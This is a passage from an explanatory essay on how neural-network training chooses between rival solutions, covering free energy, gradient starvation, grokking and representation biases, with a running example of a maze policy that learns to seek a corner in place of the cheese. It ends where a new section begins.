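Theory gives some reason to expect SGD to resemble Bayesian sampling, but only under restrictive conditions. SGD computes each step from a random batch, so its steps are noisy and it wanders around a good solution instead of settling on it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from the Bayesian posterior if this noise had the right strength, was equally strong in every direction, and did not change across the space of weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose settings such as the step size so that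 SGD approximates the posterior around a single optimum. But the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker may lie far apart in the space of weights, and sampling correctly around each would not ensure that training reached each in proportion to its volume.

### When does a better solution overtake a simpler one?

So far we have assumed that a function either fits the data or doesn't. When one solution is simpler and another fits better, Bayesian inference trades simplicity against accuracy. The free energy formula describes this trade-off.

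In place of a pass mark, each setting of the weights now gets a share of the posterior proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on n examples (leaving aside the prior, which matters less as n grows). The same shortfall therefore costs a solution more as the data accumulate. Take the region around one solution, with loss L at its best point and local learning coefficient (LLC) λ. Settings whose loss is higher than L by much more than 1/n contribute very little. That leaves the volume of settings within a tolerance of about 1/n, and by the definition of the LLC this volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total share is then roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its free energy is the negative logarithm of this quantity:

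F = nL + λ log n

The free energy is the amount of data times the loss, plus the complexity times the logarithm of the amount of data. The region with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior. As the amount of data increases, the first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity.

Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret G, which is the difference between the highest achievable expected reward and the expected reward of the policy:

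F = nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes, or runs through the environment, and λ is the policy's LLC, computed from regret instead of loss. Because rewards are not probabilities, the analysis uses a standard rule under which a policy's probability falls exponentially as its regret increases.

Now compare two policies. The regret of the simple one is higher by δG, and the LLC of the complex one is higher by δλ. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

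F(simple) − F(complex) = n·δG − δλ·log n

The two are equal when

n / log n = δλ / δG

The simple policy has most of the posterior below this critical sample size, and the complex one has most of it above. If δλ is 100 and δG is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1,000. With natural logarithms, the solution is then n ≈ 9,100, because log 9,100 is about 9.1. If δG is 0.01 instead, n rises to about 117,000.

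Suppose the complex policy seeks the cheese, the simple one seeks the corner, and the two do equally well except on distinguishing levels, where the corner-seeker loses the full reward of 1. Then δG is the share of levels that are distinguishing, so it is small when those levels are rare.

| Share of distinguishing levels | δG | Critical number of episodes | Distinguishing levels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
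| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 9,100 | 910 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 117,000 | 1,170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.4 million | 1,400 |
| None | 0 | Never | None |

The last column changes much less than the one before it. In this example, cheese-seeking needs roughly a thousand distinguishing levels to overtake corner-seeking, and making these levels rarer mostly increases the time it takes to collect them. The number needed still rises slowly, because the complex policy's disadvantage, δλ log n, grows as uninformative levels accumulate.

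If δG is zero, the complex policy never overtakes the simple one, and the simple policy's advantage grows with more data, in proportion to n^δλ. With the strict pass mark used earlier, the ratio between two functions that fit stayed constant. Here the tolerance tightens as n increases, and the complex policy loses volume faster. More training on grids with the cheese in the corner would therefore increase the advantage of whichever policy has the lower LLC. That could be the intended policy, since the formula doesn't imply that proxies are simple.

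The formula leaves out smaller terms. If the simple policy's region started out a million times larger for reasons that the LLC doesn't capture, this would add about 14 to the difference in free energy. That is small compared with 100 × 9.1 = 910 in the first row of the table, but it could determine which of two policies with similar LLCs has the lower free energy. For regret, the proof also assumes that no run can beat the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic grid if the network can represent an optimal policy, but may fail where chance affects the outcome. When the simple policy is only locally optimal, as in the first three rows, Elliott and colleagues need a further condition that researchers would have to check case by case.

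The main objection is that this describes Bayesian inference, and Elliott and colleagues call its precise relationship to SGD an open challenge. The posterior can shift from one region to a distant one as soon as their free energies cross, but SGD has to move through the weights in between, and rival solutions can interfere with each other as they form. A network could therefore keep a simple policy long after the critical sample size. It is also unclear what n means for SGD, although the number of episodes used so far is a natural choice.

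Researchers therefore use the formula to make predictions they can test. If SGD behaves similarly, training should move in sudden steps from simple solutions that perform poorly to complex ones that perform better, with the LLC rising as the loss or regret falls. Earlier studies observed such steps in small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their inputs) and in transformers, and Elliott and colleagues found them in a cheese grid. These results support the general picture, but confirming the formula would also require showing that the steps occur at the predicted sample sizes.

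### Compression and the cost of extra data

A related theory does predict sample sizes, and its authors tested them. In March 2026, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treated learning as a way of compressing the labels in a data set. The compressed file has two parts: a description of a model, and whatever further information is necessary to recover the labels from the model's predictions. Its total length is

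total bits = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p)

where L(p) is the description length of the model p and N is the number of examples. A more accurate model costs more bits once but saves some on every label. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter file after 10,000 examples. Here the price of complexity is fixed, whereas in the free energy formula it grows with log n, because more data demand more precise weights. In both theories, a complex solution that predicts the training data no better than a simple one never overtakes it.

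The theory predicts two kinds of switch as the amount of training data grows. A learner with little data should use a simple shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. With enough data, it should switch to a more complex feature that predicts better, such as the shape of the bird. Given even more data, it should switch again if a still more complex cue predicts the training labels even better, even if that cue fails elsewhere. The learner may therefore use the reliable feature only within a middle range of data sizes.

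Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to judge whether a digit in a handwritten image was smaller or greater than 5. As a simple shortcut, they coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. In other experiments, they added small watermarks of random pixels that predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. They used the prequential code described earlier to find each feature's description length, training networks on data in which only that feature was informative and measuring how quickly the networks learned it. From these lengths they calculated the number of examples at which a network should switch.

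They then trained new networks with all the features present, using data sets of different sizes. They measured how much a network relied on each feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour with less data when colour predicted the label less reliably, and needed more data to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. In the watermark experiments, reliance on the shape of the digit peaked at intermediate data sizes and then declined, as the theory predicts.

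This is the most direct evidence so far that the amount of data determines when a network switches from a simple solution to a complex one. But the test measures a feature's simplicity by how quickly a network learns it alone. The result shows that this speed predicts which feature a network will use when several are available, but it doesn't establish that networks favor short descriptions more generally. Real networks also switched gradually, while the theory compares models that each use a single kind of feature. Marty and colleagues note that ordinary tasks contain many partly informative features that may not separate so neatly.

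The upper end of the window matters for intended goals. The system that learns to label computer code from an engineer's judgements is again an example. If some of those judgements are wrong, "give the label the engineer would give" fits the data better than "give the correct label". It may also be more complex, because it requires a model of the engineer's mistakes. A preference for simplicity would then favour the intended goal while data are scarce, but enough labels with the same flaws would eventually outweigh that preference. More accurate labels would help to prevent this.

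Pretraining could move both ends of the window. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that complex features depend on, so it should need fewer new examples to adopt them. It would also need fewer examples to adopt unreliable cues that it already represents. A language model trained on a lot of text about how engineers make mistakes might need few flawed labels to start imitating those mistakes.

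## How do rival solutions compete during training?

The free energy formula compares two solutions as if each had its own region of the space of weights. But a network has one set of weights, and several partial solutions can develop in it at once. When one solution reduces the loss, it changes the updates that the others receive, so a solution that would have fitted the data well on its own can still lose. Most experiments on this competition use small networks that classify images or do arithmetic, so their results concern features and circuits (parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation). We have to infer what these results imply about goals.

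### How one feature can starve another

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes by giving each image a number, positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin m is the size of this number, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The usual loss for this task, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to the margin has size

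σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor multiplies every weight update that the image causes. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, but only about 0.018 once some feature has raised the margin to 4. Every other feature in that image then learns from a signal 28 times weaker, because the network already classifies the image correctly and confidently, leaving very little error to correct.

In a simple example, a classifier adds up two features, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Both features always point to the right class, but one has strength 3 and the other strength 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, and the classifier multiplies the weight by that same strength, so the two contributions to the margin grow in a ratio of 9 to 1. When the margin reaches 4, the strong feature has contributed 3.6 and the weak one 0.4. The weak feature alone would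 have raised the margin to about 1.6 with the same amount of training.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j:

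dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The stronger of two features provably starves the weaker when the two overlap slightly in the examples where they occur. This means that increasing the stronger feature's strength reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks.

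Pezeshki and colleagues also found the effect in ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network had to separate two curved groups of points. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight penalties and a different optimiser did not change this.

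In another experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape could predict at most 75% of them. With ordinary training, the network scored 23.7% on the test. The score rose to 68.4% when they replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the strongest feature from making the network very confident. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0%. The network with the new penalty still learned colour. On blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but with much less confidence, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

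The experiment is weaker evidence of a preference for simplicity than it first appears. Colour was probably easier to learn than shape, but it also predicted the training labels better, so a learner with no preference for simplicity would have used it too. The researchers also tuned every method on the test images, which they acknowledge would not normally be possible.

Feature strength, as the theorem defines it, also differs from simplicity. It depends on the examples and on how the untrained network's output responds to changes in its weights. Simple features may often be strong, but a complex feature that a pretrained network already detects clearly could starve a simple one.

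Pezeshki and colleagues studied classifiers, but the REINFORCE formula contains a similar factor. If a mouse chooses between two moves, the gradient of the chosen move's log-probability is proportional to one minus the move's probability. Suppose a habit of heading for the corner already gives "left" a probability of 0.982. When the mouse goes left, the factor is 0.018, as it was for the classifier with a margin of 4. The reward therefore does very little to strengthen any circuit that would favor "left" because the cheese is there.

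Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could get a perfect score by following the arrows. They argue that the network would then have no reason to learn chess, although the book contains all the information it would need, and that this is the problem rather than learning the arrows itself. This suggests that developers might get a network to learn the intended solution alongside a proxy just by keeping the proxy from using up the training signal. A network that had learned both would still need some way to resolve conflicts between them.

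### Rivals that compute the same function

Sometimes the competing solutions give the same answers everywhere. The standard example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can do this by placing the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by a certain angle. With p numbers, a circle of frequency k places the number t at the point

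(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

Changing the frequency k changes the order of the numbers around the circle. When p is the prime 59, each of the 29 possible frequencies gives each number its own point on the circle, and any of them can represent addition as rotation.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines which circles a network ends up with. The network turns each of 59 numbers into an embedding, a list of 128 values that training adjusts, and then passes two embeddings through further layers to predict the sum of the two numbers. The embeddings start random, so they contain a little of every frequency. During training, all but three to five frequencies usually shrink almost to zero.

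A frequency's strength at the start of training was the best predictor of whether it survived. Ding and colleagues repeatedly trained networks from the same initial embedding while varying the other initial weights and the split of the data, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and the share of runs in which it survived. A frequency was almost certain to survive if they raised it well above the others before training, and it rarely survived if they lowered it well below the average.

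Frequencies that shrank less over the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both initial strength and early growth predicted which frequencies survived with 83.8% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret, because predicting that every frequency dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time if three to five of the 29 survive. The interventions are much better evidence unless the classifier was tested on equal numbers of surviving and dying frequencies.

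More circles survived in wider embeddings. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding's width to the resources in an ecosystem. They compare weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, to a limit on those resources. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. As they increased weight decay from zero, gradually fewer frequencies survived.

They then tried to describe the competition with equations. They began with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey and which contain products of the populations. These fitted the data closely but had so many adjustable numbers that the predicted curves became unstable. A simpler linear system worked better:

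dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of frequency i, and αᵢⱼ is the effect of frequency j on its growth, which is negative when j hinders i and positive when j helps it. The equations still fit well with most of these coefficients set to zero. However, Ding and colleagues fitted them to the first 1,000 steps of runs they had already observed, so the equations describe the competition but don't explain why a particular frequency wins.

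The circles also depend on each other. When the researchers kept only one circle of a trained network, it could not add reliably, but three were enough to bring the loss close to zero. When they started a network with only its strongest frequency, it grew others back and finished with four circles. The network learned the task with two circles if they were the two strongest from an earlier run, but not with two random ones.

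These rival solutions compute the same function, since any successful set of circles gives the same sums. Specifying any one of the 29 frequencies takes 4.9 bits. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to expect one frequency over another, and the outcome depends mainly on which started with an advantage.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a small initial advantage decides which frequency comes to dominate a unit in their network. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies in its incoming and outgoing weights. A frequency grows faster if it is strong in both sets of weights and its waves in the two sets are well aligned. Growth makes the frequency stronger and training improves its alignment, both of which speed up further growth, so a small early lead widens quickly. They prove, for small initial weights and a simplified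 type of unit, that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best alignment comes to dominate.

The frequencies compete separately in each unit. In their main experiment, with 512 units and only 11 possible frequencies, every frequency won in at least one unit. In Ding and colleagues' network, all the units took input from one shared embedding and training used heavy weight decay, which probably explains why most frequencies disappeared. So whether a solution that loses in one unit survives elsewhere in the network may depend on the architecture.

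### Why a network may memorise first and generalise later

A network trained on part of an addition table can get every training example right while failing on the rest of the table. If training continues, it sometimes learns to get the unseen sums right too, long after reaching 100% training accuracy. Researchers call this grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which carries out the addition.

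Their explanation relies on weight decay. With this penalty, the total loss is

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. When all the training answers are right, the network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it gives the right answer the same lead over the wrong ones with a smaller norm.

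Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 8 to reach a given level of confidence, and the generalising circuit needs a norm of 5. Half the squared norm is 32 for the first and 12.5 for the second. If the network learns the memorising circuit faster, that circuit produces its answers at first. Once the generalising circuit starts to form, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. As this happens, the network's answers on the training data stay correct and its answers on the test data improve.

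Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where they could set how efficient each circuit was and how fast it learned. They got grokking when the generalising circuit was efficient but slow to learn. When they made that circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test performance never improved. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test and training performance improved together.

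The memorising circuit has to store more answers as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit already gets new sums right and doesn't have to change. At some critical data size the two are equally efficient. Training eventually favours the memorising circuit below that size and the generalising circuit above it.

Varma and colleagues tested these claims on transformers that added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. As the data set grew, networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the general method did not. They also took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on only part of the addition table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples.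 As the theory predicts, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

Neither circuit should have a clear advantage when the training set is close to the critical size. Of 200 runs, each trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six finished with middling accuracy on unseen sums. Many others stayed at that level for a long time before generalising fully. The theory allowed for this result but did not strictly require it.

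Later work generally supports the importance of data and weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar data threshold in networks with only about 12,000 parameters, and finds that grokking depends on weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long networks take to start generalising. The share of the data used for training had the steepest effect on this time. The time was also roughly proportional to the weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay shortened it by about a third.

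Efficiency does not determine which circuit forms first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared how long small transformers took to learn modular division well enough to get unseen examples right with how long they took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. According to a fitted curve, filling a tenth of a model's storage capacity with random answers took about 37 passes through the data, and filling four tenths took about 1,000. A given data set fills less of a larger model's capacity, so larger models memorise it much faster.

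Small models often generalised at once, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. Delayed generalisation appeared at around the model size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes at which the delay appeared had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48% too high. One weakness is that the times for memorising and generalising are not fully independent, because networks may also memorise some answers while they learn to generalise.

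The memorising and general solutions may overlap more than the picture of two separate circuits suggests. A network studied by He and colleagues memorised with a noisy version of the same waves it later used to add. Weight decay then removed the leftover frequencies from each unit, and test performance improved. The memorising solution in that network was partly an unfinished form of the general one, so "competition" describes the process less well.

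Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, though it takes longer and is often harder to produce. They suspect that some other tendency of gradient descent has a similar effect. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks without weight decay that learned to generalise and then lost the ability after very long training on the same data. Efficiency under weight decay cannot explain this collapse. The result is a reason not to assume that longer training always favours the more general solution.

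### When the general solution comes first

The order can also be reversed. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of 16 number puzzles. The puzzles in each sequence share a hidden list of eight numbers, called a task. In each puzzle, the model sees an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and has to predict y, which is calculated by multiplying each number in x by the corresponding hidden number, summing the results, and adding some noise. The model then sees y before moving on to the next puzzle.

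The researchers drew the hidden lists from a fixed set of M tasks, so there were two good ways to make predictions. One is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden numbers t from the examples seen so far:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

X and Y contain the earlier inputs and answers, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the amount of noise. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. This method does not depend on the M training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

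The other method stores all M tasks and takes a weighted average of them, giving more weight to those that better fit the earlier answers. At this experiment's noise level, a task whose total squared error is 1 higher than another's gets about 1/55 as much weight. When M is small, an example or two may be enough to identify the task, whereas ridge regression has to estimate eight unknown numbers. Averaging the stored tasks therefore gives a lower training loss, but it does badly on tasks outside the set.

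With very few training tasks, the transformers learned the specialised method more or less directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it until training ended. The models with 182 and 256 tasks finished in between.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the free energy formula. Each extra task makes the specialised method more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. With few tasks, the specialised method is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the formula favours it throughout training. With an intermediate number, it is more accurate but more complex, so the formula favours ridge regression early and the specialised method later. With many tasks, the gain in accuracy is so small that the switch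 to the specialised method should come very late.

Their measurements partly support this. The estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) of the specialised transformers rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary general solution began to appear. However, the estimates levelled off after 32 tasks, while the explanation requires them to keep growing. The researchers also measured the complexity only of fully trained networks, not of a network while it was passing close to ridge regression.

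It is also unclear why the networks with many tasks never specialised, when the formula implies they eventually should. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked the capacity, needed more training or become less able to change. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent follows a different rule from Bayesian inference.

Here a more complex solution replaces a simpler one because it fits the training data better, and the trade-off between loss and LLC accounts for this. That trade-off does not by itself account for grokking, in which a simpler solution replaces a more complex one that fits the training data equally well. Weight decay can also affect which solution the network ends up with. Singh and colleagues, cited by Varma and colleagues, studied transformers that first learned to classify items from examples in their input and later relied on memorised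 labels instead. With weight decay, the transformers remained good at using the examples.

### What decides a contest between two goals

In the example of the two mice, the cheese is always in the corner, so a policy that goes left and up needs no cheese detector. That probably gives it a head start in a randomly initialised network. Once it earns nearly the full reward, little signal is left for learning to find cheese. In a pretrained network that already recognises cheese, the cheese-seeking policy could have the head start instead.

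Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the reward has stopped pushing on them. It could therefore replace an early policy with one that gives the same moves with smaller weights, but only if the second policy has already begun to form. Weight decay does not favour the intended goal as such. If going to the corner takes smaller weights than finding cheese, it would strengthen the proxy.

Including training grids with the cheese elsewhere could change this, because a corner-seeking mouse would have to lose reward or memorise each exception. Memorising more exceptions takes up more of the network, while a general ability to find cheese needs no extra space for them, so the cheese-seeking policy should eventually become more efficient. Whether the network then switches depends on how long training continues, and Varma and colleagues' results suggest that switching could take a very long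 time if there are only just enough exceptions to make cheese-seeking more efficient.

Researchers could separate these influences by changing one at a time. If the same grids produced cheese-seekers from some initial weights and corner-seekers from others, a head start would be the likely cause. If the result was the same from every set of initial weights but changed when researchers removed weight decay, efficiency would be the better explanation. If corner-seekers became cheese-seekers after more training on the same grids, the earlier result would have depended on when training stopped.

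## Do simple features take up more of a network's internal representation?

When two features predict the same answer, learning the stronger one can leave little training signal for learning the other. If each feature predicts a different answer, they don't compete in this way, and a network should learn both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a network does learn both in this case, but represents the simpler one much more strongly. This matters for research on internal goals because researchers often start from whatever stands out in a network's activations.

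### One easy feature and one hard one

The network in their main experiment has four hidden layers and reads 32 binary inputs (the paper's appendix gives 64). It has two outputs, one for each of these features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. The remaining inputs are noise. The two features are statistically independent, and the network needs both for a perfect score. In the main runs, four inputs carried copies of the easy feature so that both features used the same number of inputs, but a single copy gave similar results.

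The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end it got both right on every test example. Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the penultimate layer. The network computes each of its two answers using only a weighted sum of that layer's 64 activations, so the difficult part of the calculation is already done by then.

To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, they used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value. The share of the variance that this prediction accounts for is

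R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the feature's value for input x and φ(x) is the list of activations, both with their averages subtracted. W contains the regression weights, and E is an average over test inputs. A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the activations, so it may predict the feature perfectly even if the feature explains only 1% of the variance in the activations.

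Suppose the easy feature moves the activations 3 units to either side of their average, and the hard feature moves them 1 unit to either side in another direction. Their variances are then 9 and 1. If everything else contributes 8, the easy feature explains 9/18, or 50%, of the total variance, and the hard feature about 6%. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports similar measured figures of over 50% and around 5%. Because variance grows with the square of the distance, a tenfold gap in variance is only about a threefold gap in distance.

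### Why the easy feature's share keeps growing

Even in an untrained network, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. But the feature's variance continued to grow long after the network had learned it, and grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

Lampinen and colleagues describe this as an apparent cooperative pressure and do not fully explain it. In one run that they examined unit by unit, the units that carried the most information about the hard feature by the end were those that had carried the most about the easy feature early on. As these units took on the hard feature, their response to the easy one grew too. In many units, signals about irrelevant inputs also grew. A likely explanation is that the network builds the hard feature partly from units that are already active, and strengthening the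 connections into a unit can amplify everything it carries.

Similarly, when the network learned the hard feature first, the total variance due to that feature's inputs grew further in the later phase of training. So a feature's share can increase just because the network is learning something else.

### How much of the gap comes from simplicity?

The easy feature is both simpler and learned earlier, and either could explain its larger share of the representation. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The hard feature accounted for more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than before, though still clear.

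The features also differ in how many ways a network can encode them. All the natural ways of encoding a single input are equivalent up to a linear transformation. But a network might check whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by computing either "X or Y" and "not both", or "X without Y" and "Y without X". These two methods produce different patterns in the activations.

The regression can miss units that help compute a feature. One natural way to compute the hard feature in the main experiment is to count how many of the four inputs are 1, then check whether the count is odd. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the average count is 2 in both the odd and even cases. The hard feature therefore explains none of the variance in a unit that holds the count, even if that unit is used only to compute the hard feature.

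Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by giving each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs its own term in the regression, so that it can capture any function of those inputs, including the count. This change alone left a large gap. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs had a slight lead.

Learning order and the variety of possible encodings together therefore account for most of the gap. The effect of learning order comes from training, and simplicity contributes to it because networks usually learn simple features sooner. The effect of varied encodings comes partly from the measurement, since the layer may devote a lot of variance to the hard calculation in a form that "odd or even" does not capture. The 16-pattern measure may overstate that variance, because even before training the patterns explained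 more variance than the easy feature did. Some of what they capture may therefore be leftover information that the network never uses.

Among equally difficult features, those present in half of the examples also explained more variance than those present in a tenth. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features receive more updates and so form earlier. But some difference would appear even without this effect. A yes-or-no feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. If both shifted the activations by the same amount, the common one would explain almost three times as much variance.

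### Where the bias weakens or reverses

In networks like the one above, the gap grew with the number of layers but barely changed with the width of each layer. Every optimiser the researchers tried gave a similar result until they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With moderate dropout, Adam and several other common optimisers eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature, although the easy feature still dominated earlier in training.

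They also trained transformers with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answers one after another. For images, they used plain convolutional networks and ResNets, which add residual connections.

| Network and task | Strongest in an earlier layer | Strongest just before the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, letter sequences | Features involving more letters | Simpler features |
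| Transformer, nested brackets | Maximum depth of nesting | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, English-like sentences | Sentence structure | Which noun fills each role |
| Plain convolutional network, one object | Colour | Colour, by less |
| ResNet, one object | Shape | Shape, by less |
| Either image network, three objects | Properties of one object, over relations between objects | Almost no difference |

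Simple features usually take up more of the representation than complex ones near the output of the transformers. In the encoder, features that depend on a larger part of the input often take up more. The result for nouns seems to reflect the number of possible answers, because identifying a noun means choosing among many more output values than identifying whether it is singular or plural. The transformers' decoders also represented a feature more strongly when they had to output it earlier in the sequence.

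The ResNet is the clearest exception. It learned colour first and shape last, yet shape came to explain the most variance. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the possible answers to two, the bias switched to colour and texture. They suspect that residual connections favour features spread over a larger area, but these connections did not reverse the bias in the networks with binary inputs.

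All these networks were small and learned artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible results from Fel and colleagues for ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bias towards simple features is therefore common, but I would not assume that a particular network's bias is in that direction without measuring it.

### What the bias does to conclusions drawn from activations

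Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often plot only the first two. In the network with the easy and hard features, such a plot shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible effect of the hard feature. Keeping only those two components leaves the network's accuracy on the easy feature perfect but reduces its accuracy on the hard feature to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature stays at chance until at least four components are kept.

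Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs.

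Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts, may have the same problem. They learn to reconstruct the activations with as little squared error as possible, and missing a high-variance feature adds more to that error than missing a low-variance one.

The follow-up also gives an extreme theoretical example, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. Every intermediate step contains the information the calculation needs, but in a form designed to be unreadable. Such schemes are too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody suggests that trained networks use them, but they prove that a system can compute with a feature that no simple analysis of its activations would find.

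Changing the activations and watching the effect is a better test, but it does not remove the bias, because researchers usually choose what to change by looking for strong signals first. A large edit to one feature can also hide the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues compare the result to searching under a streetlight. They still think analysing activations is useful, because the features it finds often do matter, though others may matter too.

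### A large share of variance is not control over behaviour

In the original study, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the directions they had found affected the network's answers. For each feature, they computed the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip every answer about the easy feature without changing any about the hard one. They could also flip the answers about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, except when the edits were extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller edit than flipping those about the easy one.

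In the earlier example, the hard feature moves the activations a third as far as the easy one, but the final layer can give it a weight three times as large. The two features then affect their outputs equally, despite a ninefold difference in variance.

The variance matters more when a network has to learn something new from the same activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the penultimate layer to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers used both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more reliable.

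Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a linear classifier would do this. If it has a penalty on squared weights, the penalty is proportional to

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations in direction k and vₖ measures how much the classifier's output depends on that direction, after rescaling every direction to the same variance. Relying on a low-variance direction takes larger weights and so costs more. With variances of 9 and 1 and two features that always agree, the cheapest way to reach a given output takes 90% from the first and 10% from the second. Training without a penalty tends towards a similar solution when the classifier can separate the classes perfectly.

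Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which would make the split in this example 50:50. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial examples with two informative features. One almost always matched the label, while the other matched it 90% of the time but was five times as large. An ordinary classifier relied heavily on the larger feature and used noise to memorise the exceptions, then did badly on new data where the larger feature no longer predicted the label. After whitening, accuracy on the new data was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. This analysis covers linear classifiers on fixed activations, so it doesn't show that whitening would change what a whole network learns.

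### When a network represents a feature but ignores it

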